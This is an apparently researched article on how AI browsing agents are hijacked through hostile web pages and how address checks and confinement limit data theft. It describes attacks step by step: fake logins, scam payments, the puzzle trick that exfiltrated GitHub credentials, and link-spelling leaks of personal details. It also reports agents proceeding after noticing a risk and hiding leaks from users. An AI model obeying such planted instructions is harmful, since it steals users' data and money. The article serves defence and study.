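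The study tested GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 using the Browser Use framework. On average, agents clicked through to the fake login in 93% of tasks and entered data in 86%, or roughly nine in ten of the tasks where they reached the form. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 did both most consistently, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2 more often stopped partway or went back to the original task.

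The agent's design made some difference. With GPT-4o as the model, Guo and colleagues compared Browser Use with LiteWebAgent, which decides on an action and then separately finds the right element on the page, and Skyvern, which has separate components for planning, acting and checking. Depending on the agent, 84% to 94% of tasks led to the fake login, and 68% to 89% (79% on average) led to a leak. Skyvern's checking component didn't necessarily help. Guo and colleagues suggest that once such an agent has accepted the login as part of its plan, checking its progress may help it finish the form.

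Each page also had nine chances to cause a leak, from three tasks run three times each. Every page produced at least one leak with all four models on Browser Use, while a few pages produced none with the other two frameworks. Adding warnings to the instructions or supervising the agent's actions reduced the leaks but did not eliminate them.

The experiment started by sending the agent to the attacker's copy of a page, so it doesn't show how often agents would get there. Checking the address might also have stopped some of these attacks. An agent could pass this test by refusing every login, which would make it useless for many real tasks. *CredLeakBench* (2026) addresses this by testing whether agents verify who will receive account information while still completing legitimate work.

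### Agents that notice the scam and continue

An agent can recognise a scam and still comply with it. Roy and colleagues gave four models a user's personal details, including a social security number, a payment card and a password, and sent the models to 91 fake websites. Sixteen human reviewers could not reliably tell these sites from captures of real phishing pages. With no privacy guidance, Claude Haiku 4.5 leaked critical data in 54.5% of sessions, GPT-5 mini in 61.0%, Llama 4 Scout in 82.3% and Gemini 3 Flash in 93.1%.

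Warnings helped some models much more than others. The strongest one, which told the agent to stop and consider whether the site was safe before submitting anything, reduced average leakage from 72.7% to 49.4%, but Llama 4 Scout improved by only about five percentage points. With this warning, agents still submitted critical data in 35.9% of sessions where they had described the site as suspicious, compared with 66.1% where they had not.

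The study also reports no leaks on ten harmless sites that asked for similar information. This is less reassuring than it sounds because a leak counted only if the data reached an attacker's server, which a harmless site wouldn't have.

The most recent evidence comes from Wu, Liu and colleagues, who in November 2026 published tests of six models on 363 reconstructed scam websites in 26 languages. An agent counted as deceived if it took the final step of the scam, such as paying or submitting a password. The deception rate ranged from 11% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 35% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. All six models completed at least 94% of tasks on legitimate sites, so they weren't avoiding scams by refusing to do anything.

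These agents went ahead with 28% of scams that asked for a payment but only 2% of those that asked for credentials, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. The rate was 8% for scams involving fake virus warnings or malicious downloads.

Newer models probably account for some of the drop from *LoginTrap*'s 86% to *ScamWorld*'s 2%, but the two experiments also used different kinds of attack. *ScamWorld* reproduces scams written for people, while *LoginTrap* refines its message against AI models until it works. The newer models might do much worse against messages refined in that way.

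In 45% of the cases where the agent was deceived, it had first mentioned a specific risk. One agent questioned a $150 rental deposit to a private individual because the site said the deposit would not count towards the rent, but then paid it. Agents that went ahead after expressing a concern usually cited the user's request. They treated an instruction to book the rental as permission to accept whatever terms the site added.

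The same models identified 97% of the scam sites when the researchers asked them whether each site was legitimate. A test by 1Password, which sells a password manager, found a similar gap. According to Help Net Security's *1Password open sources a benchmark to stop AI agents from leaking credentials*, some models that identify phishing pages almost perfectly may still carry out the scam when working as agents.

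One reason may be that a task directs the model's attention elsewhere. When Wu, Liu and colleagues added a sentence to the user's request warning that some sites might be scams, deception fell by 24 percentage points across three models, to a few per cent at most. Completion of legitimate tasks fell by three points. Real scams may be harder to avoid, because the researchers made sure that every test site showed a warning sign before the final step, whereas a fake shop outside the study may look normal until the goods fail to arrive.

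### A game with the wrong answers

LayerX tested a different kind of persuasion, in which the page convinces the agent that the usual rules don't apply. The company sells browser security, so it benefits from public concern about AI browsers. Mascellino (2026) reported the test in June in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*. A user asks the agent to solve a puzzle on a web page. The puzzle rejects 4 as the answer to 2 + 2 and accepts 5, so the agent learns that wrong answers win. It then receives an instruction to open another page and copy the contents of a text box. That page redirects to the user's work repository on GitHub, where the browser is already signed in. The agent copies login credentials from a file there and submits them as its final answer to the puzzle.

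All six tools that LayerX tested did this. The company reported the problem to their makers between October 2025 and January 2026, and describes their responses as follows:

| Tool | Maker | Response, according to LayerX |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas | OpenAI | Fixed |
| Comet | Perplexity | Closed the report without acting |
| Claude extension for Chrome | Anthropic | Attempted a fix, which failed |
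| Fellou | Fellou | No response |
| Genspark Browser | Genspark | No response |
| Sigma Browser | Sigmabrowser | No response |

The credentials were harmless test data. LayerX's report shows that the attack could work on all six tools, but it gives no success rate over repeated runs. It includes no comparison in which the page asks for the same file without a game, so it doesn't show how much the game contributed. The damage also depended on the agent being able to carry data from one site to another.

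### Attacks on the open web

Google looked for prompt injections on real websites by searching Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages, for known patterns. Most of the matches were educational, such as research papers and security articles that quoted attacks. After Google filtered these out, the remainder included some malicious attacks, along with pranks, helpful guidance, search-engine manipulation and attempts to keep AI agents away, as SecurityWeek reported.

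The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Some pages tried to make an agent delete all the files on its user's machine, but Google thought these simple attempts were unlikely to succeed. Google mostly found individuals running experiments or playing pranks. Its scan left out social media, where strangers write nearly everything, so it may have missed a large share of the attempts.

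Unit 42 found more ambitious attacks, though the most common kind, at 28.6% of attempts, was also fairly harmless and only aimed to make a model produce irrelevant output. Others tried to get an AI to send $5,000 to a PayPal account, buy a pair of running shoes or approve a fraudulent advertisement. Unit 42 called the advertisement attack the first reported case of its kind, but knew of no confirmed success against a working ad-review system.

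The payment scam that Zscaler reported in July has the clearest criminal purpose. Zscaler built an agent with web browsing and payment tools, set no spending limit and ran it with 26 models. Four models paid: two versions of Llama, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. An imitation DeBank site fooled GPT-5.4 when the agent also saw other pages but not the real site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 when the agent saw only the fake. No model was fooled when it could compare the fake site with the real one.

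Zscaler describes these results as "measurable real-world impact", but the test used no real money. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, though SC Media reports that none matched the small amount requested on the site. Those payments may have come from earlier scams. The site also displayed its payment options to human visitors, so even a matching payment wouldn't have proved that an agent was the victim. A Zscaler researcher told SC Media that the attacker might have kept prices low to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits.

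The running-shoe site in Unit 42's report also appears in Zscaler's list of sites linked to the payment scam, so the two reports shouldn't be counted as independent evidence of how common these attacks are.

The field reports show that people are trying to hijack agents and that some attackers want money. None documents a user who lost money or data because a browsing agent followed a planted instruction. Such losses could easily go unnoticed, especially if each is only $3.

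### Pages that only agents see

A website can send different pages to different visitors. Many sites already try to distinguish automated visitors from people, usually to block unwanted bots. *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (2026) describes the signals they can use. Some come with the request, such as the visitor's network and technical details about its software. Scripts on the page can then examine the browser and measure behaviour, including mouse movements, how long each key stays down and how quickly the visitor reacts to a new field.

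An attacker could use the same signals to send people a normal page and send agents a copy with added instructions. If the site could recognise the agent only by its behaviour, a script could change the page after it loaded. A user who opened the link to check the agent's work would see nothing wrong, and a security scanner that the site misidentified as a person would find nothing either.

Sites can have legitimate reasons to serve agents a separate version of a page. Cloudflare, for example, openly converts pages to Markdown for agents to save tokens. In the field cases from Unit 42 and Zscaler, attackers mostly relied on text in the page that was hard for people to see, and they don't appear to have used agent-only pages.

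When a site may treat agents differently from human visitors, scanning the exact copy of the page that the agent received is safer than having the agent imitate a human. A second copy fetched by other software might be different. Imitating a human could help the agent avoid special treatment, but it would also help it get past the defences that legitimate sites use against abusive bots.

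## Checking an address before the agent fetches it

The software checks an address before the agent requests the page, so it can use only the text of the address, a record of where the address came from, and any lists its developer keeps.

An address check can look for a hostile site or for private data in the address, which are separate problems. Opening an unknown hobbyist's page at its public address reveals almost nothing about the user, even if the page is full of false claims, whereas an address on a famous site can carry the user's bank balance in its query. Site lists and reputation scores are used to assess the site. OpenAI's public-index rule and Anthropic's provenance rule are meant to establish that the agent did not build the address out of private data, regardless of the site's character.

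### Lists of allowed sites

An allow list names the domains an agent may contact. The software compares the host in each address with the list and refuses the address if the host isn't on it. A short list gives a strong guarantee, because the agent can't send a request directly to any other server.

In the fetch tool that Anthropic offers to developers, a list entry for `example.com` also covers `docs.example.com` and every other subdomain, though a developer can narrow an entry to one path. Anthropic also warns about letters from other alphabets. Using a Cyrillic "а" in "amazon.com" produces a different domain that looks the same to a person. A block list that names the real Amazon domain won't stop the lookalike, but an allow list will, unless the developer has pasted the lookalike into it.

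An allow list stops leaks only if strangers can't collect data on the listed sites, which is surprisingly hard to ensure. Willison has collected several failures. The email app Superhuman let its AI load images from `docs.google.com`. Google Forms runs on the same domain and saves data sent in an address, so an attacker's email could make the AI submit the contents of other emails to the attacker's form. The default list in Google's coding tool Antigravity included `webhook.site`, where anyone can record incoming requests. Salesforce's list still contained a domain whose registration had expired, and security researchers registered it and received customer data.

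Even the developer's own domain can be used to steal data. Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works with a user's files, could contact Anthropic's servers. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) describes an attack, built by the security company PromptArmor, that gave the agent the attacker's Anthropic account key and had it upload the user's files to that account. *The Read-Only Lie* (dyb.mataroa.blog) lists a similar case from June 2026, in which Anthropic removed Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, from a list of pre-approved domains.

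The software applied its list correctly in all these cases, but the list named the owner of a domain, and the data went to someone else who could use that domain.

Allow lists also block most of the web. For the printer task, a list of only the manufacturer's domain might be enough, but an agent researching a medical question can't predict which hospitals, journals and agencies it will need. OpenAI rejected a list of trusted sites as its main defence partly for this reason, and partly because frequent false alarms can teach people to click through warnings.

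### Lists of known bad sites

A block list works the other way round. The software refuses the listed sites and allows everything else.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, appears to check addresses against a blocklist before fetching them. According to *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* (2025), its fetch tool first limits the length of the address, switches `http` to `https` and removes any login details. It then sends the host to an Anthropic server, which returns whether the tool may fetch from that domain. *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* infers that the server keeps a list of obviously malicious domains. Because the tool sends only the host, the check itself doesn't pass on private data in the path or query.

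Block lists rarely interrupt legitimate work, so adding one has little downside. However, they protect only against sites that somebody has already reported. An attacker who wants to collect leaked data can register a new domain that no list contains yet. A block list also can't protect the agent from a hostile comment on a reputable forum unless the developer blocks the whole forum.

### Reputation scores

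Reputation scores cover sites that nobody has listed. A scoring service might base its score on the domain's age, host and traffic, and on whether neighbouring sites have spread malware. The developer sets a threshold, and the software refuses or flags any address that scores below it.

The result is an estimate, so it can't guarantee that a particular request is safe. A stricter threshold catches more bad sites but also rejects more new businesses and personal pages, which have little history to judge. Attackers can also acquire a good history by registering an expired domain. The expired Salesforce domain, for example, would have come with years of respectable use when its new owners registered it.

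Some developers use cruder signals, such as domain endings popular with spammers. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule that blocked endings including `.xyz` and `.top`, along with any path containing words such as "collect" or "leak". Such a rule is easy to write, but it would reject a stamp collector's page at `/collecting` and miss an attacker who renamed the path. Reputation also doesn't show whether the agent needs the site. Chrome's agent checks that separately before adding a new site to a task.

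### Why redirects defeat a check on the first domain

A trusted news site may have a forwarding page that sends visitors to whatever address appears in its query. Sites commonly use such pages to count clicks on outgoing links. An attacker could persuade the agent to request the forwarding page with the attacker's address and some private data in the query.

The check approves the request because the domain is the news site's. The news site's server then replies with a redirect to the attacker's server, the agent's software follows it automatically, and the attacker's server records the data. The software never checked the attacker's address against the list, which would have blocked it.

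The remedy is to check every address in the redirect chain before requesting it. Documentation for Claude Code hosted by Mintlify describes a simple method: when a page redirects to a different host, the fetch tool stops and reports the destination to the model, which must make a new request to continue. This adds a step whenever a legitimate site has moved. It also doesn't fix the weaknesses of the list itself, since the final destination may be an approved site where strangers can collect data.

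### OpenAI's public-index rule

OpenAI adopted its rule after several years of leaks and partial fixes. In early 2023, Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, told the company that ChatGPT could leak data by loading an image from an address that contained the data. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* reports that OpenAI added an address check in December 2023 without explaining how it decided which addresses were safe. Rehberger later found ways around the check and discovered that the Mac and iPhone apps lacked it.

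The security company Radware demonstrated ShadowLeak, an attack in which instructions hidden in an email made ChatGPT add private data to a web address and open it. OpenAI responded by restricting how ChatGPT could alter addresses. *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack as a vicious cycle in AI* describes how Radware got around this restriction with a second attack, ZombieAgent. The attacker supplied a set of ready-made addresses, each ending in a different letter or digit, so ChatGPT could spell out the data by opening them in the right order without altering any of them. OpenAI then limited which links from emails ChatGPT could open, and links that appeared in a well-known public index were among those allowed.

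In January 2026, OpenAI set out the general rule:

1. A crawler, a program that explores the web by following links, records the public addresses it finds. It has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data.
2. When an agent is about to load an address automatically, the software looks for that exact address in the crawler's records.
3. If the address is there, the agent loads it.
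4. If not, the software either tells the agent to try a different site or shows the user a warning. The warning explains that the link is unverified and may include information from the conversation, and the user decides whether to open it.

Embrace The Red adds that ChatGPT seems to treat an address as safe for the rest of the session if the user typed it.

The rule works because the crawler found the address independently of the conversation. The printer manufacturer's support page is probably in the index, but the same address with the user's email added to the query is not, so the agent can't load it silently. Requiring an exact match also blocks the forwarding trick, because even if the news site's forwarding page is in the index, the version that contains this user's data won't be.

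An indexed address can still redirect somewhere else. For an agent that isn't signed in to anything, this adds little risk of a leak, because the server can put into the redirect only what it already knows about the visitor. The risk is greater in a signed-in browser, because a site that recognises the user could include personal details in the next address.

The rule covers only data leaked through the address without the user noticing. OpenAI warns that a page whose address passes the check can still contain harmful instructions or attempts to manipulate the user.

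The rule also rejects harmless addresses. A page published an hour ago may not be in the index yet, and most pages that a site generates for one visitor, such as the results of a filtered product search, are not in it either. OpenAI's announcement gives no figure for how often this happens, so it is hard to tell how much the rule hinders an agent's work.

Finally, the rule protects only the software that applies it. PromptArmor's *Threat Intelligence* describes how data can leak when people talk to an agent through apps such as Slack or Telegram, which fetch a preview of any link in a message. If a prompt injection makes the agent write a link containing private data, the app may request the address as soon as the message arrives. The agent never fetches anything, so a check on its fetch tool doesn't run.

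### Claude's provenance rule

Under Anthropic's rule, Claude's fetch tool accepts only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation. The rule needs no index of the web, and it lets the agent open a newly published page as soon as a search engine has found it.

The rule depends on which parts of the conversation count as approved sources. Willison (2025), in *Claude API*, praised the ban on composed addresses when Anthropic released the tool, but noticed that developers could weaken it by pasting outside text into the user's message, as many applications do. An email summariser, for example, might paste in the whole email. The tool would then treat every link in the email as supplied by the user, and a ZombieAgent-style list of addresses would pass.

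*The Memory Heist* (Paul, 2026) describes a different gap in the ordinary Claude chat app. The app is a tempting target because it keeps a summary of the user's past conversations and can search the full history. Paul asked Claude to open a test-site address with Paul's name in the path, and the fetch tool rejected the address. But the tool accepted links that appeared on a page it had already fetched, because people want an agent to be able to click from one page to the next.

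Paul therefore built a site where each page had a link for every possible next letter. Claude could spell out a word by following links, and the server's log recorded each choice. All of these addresses were on pages that Claude had fetched, so the tool allowed them.

Simple instructions did not reliably persuade Claude to do this, so Paul disguised the site as a coffee shop's website behind a security check that required AI assistants to identify their users. Claude gave away Paul's name, employer and home city. According to dyb.mataroa.blog, Paul had never told Claude the city, and Claude had inferred it from the name of a school hackathon. Willison (2026) notes in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* that the site showed the false check only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude.

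Anthropic told Paul that it had already found the problem internally. It then stopped the tool from following links found in fetched pages. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* also reports this change and says it prevents the attack "for now".

The repair may not apply everywhere. Anthropic's developer documentation still listed earlier fetch results as a permitted source of addresses after the repair. Anthropic may have changed only the chat app, or the documentation may be out of date. Developers who use the tool in their own products should test whether the stricter rule applies before relying on it. Anthropic's documentation advises them to use the tool only in trusted environments or with data that isn't sensitive.

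### What an agent loses when it can't follow links

Research often consists of following links. An agent that reads a news story about a medical trial should open the trial itself, which the story usually links to. Under the stricter rule, the agent has to search for the trial by name, which may not return the right page, or ask the user to paste the link. Dyb.mataroa.blog points out that the agent also can't open page two of an article or move between the pages of a software manual. In the printer task, the agent could open the support page from the search results but not the driver page it links to.

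The agent's answers may also get worse if it can't open the original source, because it may rely instead on somebody's summary or on whichever page ranks well in a search. Nobody seems to have measured this effect for Claude.

Dyb.mataroa.blog suggests, as a compromise, letting the agent follow links only on domains the user has named in the conversation. Under this rule, an agent that came across Paul's coffee shop in search results couldn't have followed the links on its site. The rule wouldn't help if the user asked the agent to visit the shop, and the user would have to approve each new site during a long research task.

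### How much can still leak

Neither rule removes the leak entirely, because the agent still chooses which permitted address to open. An attacker who owns several of these addresses can learn information from which one the agent opens.

One bit distinguishes two possibilities, and a choice among *N* addresses carries log2(*N*) bits. With 36 addresses, one for each letter and digit, every visit carries about 5.2 bits, and with 4,096 addresses, it carries 12. Embrace The Red points out that a large blog probably already has 36 pages in OpenAI's index, and that an attacker could go much further by teaching the model a code that uses thousands of pages.

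Paul's pages each had 27 links, one for each letter and one for a hyphen, so each visit leaked 4.75 bits. The attack took about 30 visits and leaked roughly 143 bits in total, according to an estimate on dyb.mataroa.blog. That small amount of data was enough to reveal a name, an employer and a city.

The address rules make leaks much slower. Anthropic's tool accepts addresses of up to 250 characters. If an attacker could make the agent fill 200 of those characters with private letters and digits, a single request would carry about 1,034 bits. If the agent could only choose among 36 addresses, one for each letter or digit, sending the same text would take 200 visits. Stealing a conversation history this way would therefore be very slow, but stealing a password would not.

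The next step is to stop the agent from fetching the same address twice. Embrace The Red suggests either banning repeat visits or using a cache, a store of recently fetched pages. If the agent asks for a cached page, the software returns the stored copy and no request reaches the attacker's server. If an agent spelled "banana" by fetching one address per letter, the attacker's log would show only "ban".

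This breaks the simplest code, but a better code loses very little. If the agent visits *k* different addresses out of *N*, the order of its visits can carry log2(*N* × (*N* − 1) × … × (*N* − *k* + 1)) bits. For ten visits among 36 addresses, that is 49.7 bits, compared with 51.7 when repeats are possible. The following table gives the smallest number of visits that could carry a secret, assuming the best possible code:

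| Secret | Size in bits | 36 addresses | 36 addresses, no repeats | 4,096 addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to a yes-or-no question | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Four-digit PIN | 13.3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Sixteen-digit number | 53.2 | 11 | 11 | 5 |
| 128-bit encryption key | 128 | 25 | 30 | 11 |

A ban on fetching the same address twice limits how much information the agent can pass to an attacker through the order of its visits. With only 36 addresses, that order can carry at most about 138 bits. A model might struggle to apply the most efficient code unaided, but the attacker can make the task easier by using a separate set of 36 addresses for each position in the text. Spelling ten characters without repeats then takes 360 addresses, so the ban also forces the attacker to get more pages into the index.

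A ban on repeats would not have affected Paul's attack, because each page's address included all the letters so far, which made it new. OpenAI's index would have been a much better defence, because the attack could spell any ten-character text only if the index contained 27^10 addresses, or about 206 trillion, for the last letter alone.

Caching leaks less if it also hides the order of the visits, for instance because the software fetches many pages at once. The attacker then learns only which of the 36 pages the agent opened, which is at most 36 bits whatever code the attacker designs.

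These measures can get in the way when an agent has a good reason to reload a page, such as to see whether an item is back in stock. A cache can also make the agent confidently report old information. In Classmethod's *The story about how Claude's Web Fetch tool doesn't necessarily return the latest information* (2026), Claude repeatedly insisted that a type of table in Slack could hold 101 rows and 10,000 characters. Slack's documentation gave 201 rows and 20,000 characters, and Claude was most likely reading an old stored copy. Developers can turn off this cache, but the writer found no way to do so in the chat app.

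A limit on the number of fetches is simpler. If an agent may make ten requests and an attacker controls 4,096 permitted addresses, the choice of addresses can carry at most 120 bits. Anthropic offers developers such a limit but sets none by default. Software could also check for suspicious patterns, such as a series of addresses on one site, each one character longer than the last. According to dyb.mataroa.blog, ordinary page numbers can look similar, so such a detector would need other signals.

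### Telling the model to be careful, or blocking the request

All these checks run outside the model. A developer could instead warn the model about leaks and rely on it to refuse, which would avoid having to maintain lists. Lan and colleagues at eBay compared the two approaches.

In one experiment, researchers gave an agent running on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, some sensitive data and asked it to summarise a web page. The page's title, description, body or link text contained instructions to send the data to an attacker's server. Data reached the attacker in 423 of 480 runs with these pages (88%), and in none of 120 runs with harmless pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's final answer gave no sign of the leak, so a user who read only that answer would not have noticed it.

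The researchers then took one of the most effective versions of the attack and ran it 30 times against each of several defences:

| Defence | Runs with an attempted leak | Runs with a successful leak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction never to obey web pages | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Labels marking page text as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Both the instruction and the labels | 56.7% | 56.7% |
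| Allow list | 100% | 0% |
| Rule against suspicious addresses | 83.3% | 0% |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 23.3% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking text | 0% | 0% |

The allow list gives the clearest result. The model tried to leak the data in every test, and the software blocked all of its attempts. The defence didn't depend on the model's judgement, so it should work equally well with a model that is easier to fool. But the perfect score was almost certain in advance, because the researchers deliberately chose an attacker's domain that wasn't on the list. They didn't test an attacker who used a Google Form or a forwarding page on an approved site, and they acknowledge that such attacks could succeed.

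The other perfect scores are weaker evidence. The rule against suspicious addresses, which Lan and colleagues call "redirect detection", checks for bad domain endings and suspicious words but doesn't follow redirects. It probably worked here because the attacker's path contained the word "collect". The filter for random-looking text had nothing to block because the model never tried to leak the data in those runs. The researchers suggest that the model avoided random-looking text because of the monitoring, but they don't explain how it could have known about a filter that runs after the model makes a request.

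That filter's published threshold also looks too high. The filter blocks a value longer than ten characters if its entropy, a measure of how varied the characters are, exceeds 4 bits per character. The paper's example key, SECRET_API_KEY_12345, has an entropy of about 3.8, so the filter would let it through.

An attacker can also split the data across several requests. When Lan and colleagues had the agent send the data in four pieces, at least one request reached the attacker in 77% of runs, compared with 99% when the agent sent it all at once. The split attack was less reliable because the small model had to keep track of more steps. But each piece was about four characters long, too short for the filter for random-looking text to examine. Catching these leaks requires software that checks a series of requests together.

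The experiment made the attack easy because the model was small and old, the sensitive data was already in its context, and its basic instructions contained no security advice. Lan and colleagues argue that more capable models could be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better, but they tested only one model, and in other studies newer models have often resisted planted instructions better. The percentages for the warnings therefore probably don't apply to current agents. The case for blocking requests in software is stronger, because a model that rarely obeys a hostile page can still leak a password when it does.

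### The checks compared

The site-based checks and the address-based rules fail in different ways, so a developer can usefully combine them:

| Check | Input | Rule | Guarantee | Main failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow list | Host, sometimes with a path | Fetch only from listed sites | No direct request to an unlisted site | Strangers collect data on a listed site; redirects escape a check on the first domain; useful sites are missing |
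| Block list | Host | Refuse listed sites | No direct request to a listed site | New domains; hostile text on respectable sites |
| Reputation score | Domain's age, host and history | Refuse sites below a threshold | None, only better odds | New honest sites score badly; attackers take over old domains |
| Public-index rule | Exact address and a crawler's records | Load automatically only if the crawler has recorded the address | The address doesn't contain data taken from the conversation | Choices among indexed addresses leak a little; new and personalised pages need approval |
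| Provenance rule | Exact address and the conversation | Fetch only if the address came from an approved source | The model didn't compose the address | An approved source contains an attacker's menu of links; a stricter rule stops the agent following useful ones |

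## Limiting what the agent can reach

A page can pass an address check and still be hostile. In the printer example, the planted comment was in a forum on the manufacturer's real site. Confinement limits the damage by restricting what the agent can reach.

Confinement helps even against new attacks that nobody has learned to recognise. The drawback is that it equally restricts an agent that is working properly.

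### The three ingredients of data theft

An attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, reads content the attacker controls and can send information to the outside world. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining these three abilities, because removing any one of them blocks the theft. Without private data, the agent has nothing to leak. If it never reads untrusted content, it never receives the attacker's instructions, and if it can't send information out, it can't pass data to the attacker even if it follows those instructions.

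A browsing agent can't do its job without reading strangers' pages, so designers usually restrict one of the other two ingredients. According to Willison, AI companies fixed most of the reported thefts by closing the route the data had taken. But a browser has many routes. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, from the security company Trail of Bits, describes two that use only trusted domains. In one, the agent tries to open a nonexistent Wikipedia subdomain whose name contains the stolen data. The computer has to look up that name, and anyone who can observe unencrypted lookups can read it. In the other, the agent searches Google for the data together with some rare words, which the attacker monitors through the search reports Google gives site owners.

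Trail of Bits divides an agentic browser and its surroundings into four "trust zones": the chat, including everything the agent remembers from it; the outside servers that run the model; the websites the user visits, each with its own private data; and the rest of the internet, including attackers' sites. Harm occurs when data crosses between zones without proper controls. The company names four kinds of crossing, three of which match Willison's ingredients:

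| Crossing | Example | Ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Internet to chat (INJECTION) | The agent reads a hostile page | Untrusted content |
| User's websites to chat (CTX_IN) | The agent reads the user's inbox | Private data |
| Chat to internet (CTX_OUT) | The agent opens an address containing the user's name | A way to send data out |
| Chat to user's websites (REV_CTX_IN) | The agent signs the user in to an account | None |

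The last crossing allows an attack that the three-ingredient rule misses. Trail of Bits built a page containing a login link for an attacker's account. When the user asked for a summary of the page, the agent opened the link and silently signed the user in to that account. The user might then enter private information there, thinking the account was their own.

The company tested several products but didn't name them, because their makers declined to coordinate on disclosure. It also gave no success rates, so its examples show that these attacks are possible but not how often they work.

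The three-ingredient rule is also limited to data theft. A hijacked agent can buy something or delete a file without sending any private data to the attacker, so a designer has to restrict its actions as well.

### Seven browsers and the same-origin policy

In late January and early February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested whether agents in seven browsers respected the same-origin policy, the browser rule that keeps data from different sites apart. They built test pages with embedded frames and asked each agent to read them, type into them and follow instructions on them. They tested ChatGPT Atlas with and without its agent mode.

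| Browser | Reads frames from other sites | Types when the user asks | Types when the page asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | With permission | With permission |
| Brave Leo AI | No | No | No |
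| Edge with Copilot | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

An agent that can read across sites and type can carry data past the same-origin policy. Suppose a user opens a page that shows their account details and has an advertisement in a frame. The attack proceeds as follows:

1. The user asks the agent to summarise the page.
2. The agent reads the account details and the advertisement, which contains instructions for AI agents.
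3. Following those instructions, the agent types its summary, account details included, into a form inside the advertisement.
4. The form submits itself, and the data goes to the attacker's server.

The browser blocks none of this because no script has read another site's data. The agent moved the data itself, using the access the browser gave it.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner made this attack work on Atlas in agent mode. They also made the reverse work, where a hostile page steals from a site embedded in it. The reverse attack is less dangerous in practice because many sensitive sites block embedding or load without the user logged in.

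Chrome, Claude for Chrome and Comet had the abilities the attack needs, but their models refused the researchers' simple instructions, and the researchers didn't try more sophisticated ones. In these three products, the separation between sites was therefore only as strong as the model's resistance to prompt injection.

Some agents had other risky abilities. Claude for Chrome and Atlas in agent mode could read a password that the page displayed as dots. Claude for Chrome could also run its own code on any page, including inside frames from other sites, because it was a browser extension with permission to access every domain. Firefox's agent, by contrast, received only the text of the outer page, and only after the user clicked a "Summarize page" button.

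The researchers reported their findings to every vendor more than 60 days before publication. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent thoughtful replies. OpenAI declined the report because it didn't include a full end-to-end prompt injection attack. Anthropic and Perplexity hadn't replied when the paper appeared. According to the paper, Firefox hadn't replied either, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner's online summary, updated in April, lists Firefox both as having declined the report and as not having replied.

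None of the vendors appears to have announced a fix for this attack, and a related weakness was still present a few months later. In June, *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported tests in which an agent handled private data on one site and then visited another that contained instructions to write that data into a post, message or form. Atlas, running GPT-5.5, followed the instructions in 99 of 150 runs (66%), and Comet, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, in 92 of 150 (61%). These attacks relied on what the agent remembered from the first site, so they don't show whether anyone had fixed the problem with frames.

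### Chrome's origin sets and critic

Google designed its Chrome agent to enforce some separation even after a successful prompt injection. Parker's *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (December 2025) describes the design. Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026) reported the launch of the agent, called auto browse, the following month.

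For each task, Chrome keeps two lists of origins. The agent can read content from "read-only" origins, and it can also click and type on "read-writable" ones. The planner, the model that reads pages and chooses actions, can propose a new origin but can't add it. A separate gating function decides whether the origin is relevant to the task.

Another model, the User Alignment Critic, checks each action the planner proposes and vetoes those that don't serve the user's goal. It receives a description of the action but no unfiltered web content. The gating function doesn't receive web content either, so instructions on a hostile page can't reach either of them directly.

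Suppose a user asks for a plain blue T-shirt under $20 from a particular shop and wants the agent to check a review site first. If every check works, the full design handles the task as follows:

1. The planner proposes the shop and the review site. The gating function makes the shop read-writable and the review site read-only.
2. The agent opens the review site, where a frame contains an advertisement from a third site. That site is on neither list, so Chrome doesn't show the frame to the model.
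3. A planted review instructs the agent to look up the user's address in their webmail. The webmail site isn't on either list, and a version of the critic refuses to add it because buying a T-shirt doesn't require reading email.
4. On the shop's site, another planted review instructs the agent to add a gift card to the basket. The lists allow clicks there, but the critic sees that a gift card isn't part of the request and vetoes the click. The planner receives feedback and tries something else.
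5. The agent puts a shirt in the basket and asks the user to complete the payment.

Chrome also limits addresses composed by the model to known public ones, much like OpenAI's public-index rule.

The design still leaves gaps. The agent can carry data from any site it can read to any site it can write to, so a task that needs both webmail and a public forum remains risky. The critic can also misjudge an action if the description it receives is incomplete. For example, if a button labelled "Add to basket" also adds a warranty, the proposed click may look harmless. Google hasn't published figures on how often the critic misses a bad action or vetoes a good one. Roesner and Kohlbrenner note that it is also unclear how Chrome decides which origins are relevant, or how well that decision withstands malicious input.

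The first version tracked only the read-writable list, not the read-only list that keeps the advertisement from the model in step 2. Soon after the launch, Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Gemini could read frames from other sites, which is consistent with this omission.

It is unclear whether Chrome now enforces the read-only list. In *Future Mode Part 2*, Berschadski (2026) wrote in August that Chrome uses the critic and restricts the agent to origins strictly relevant to its task, but didn't mention separate lists for reading and writing.

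### Tracking where data came from

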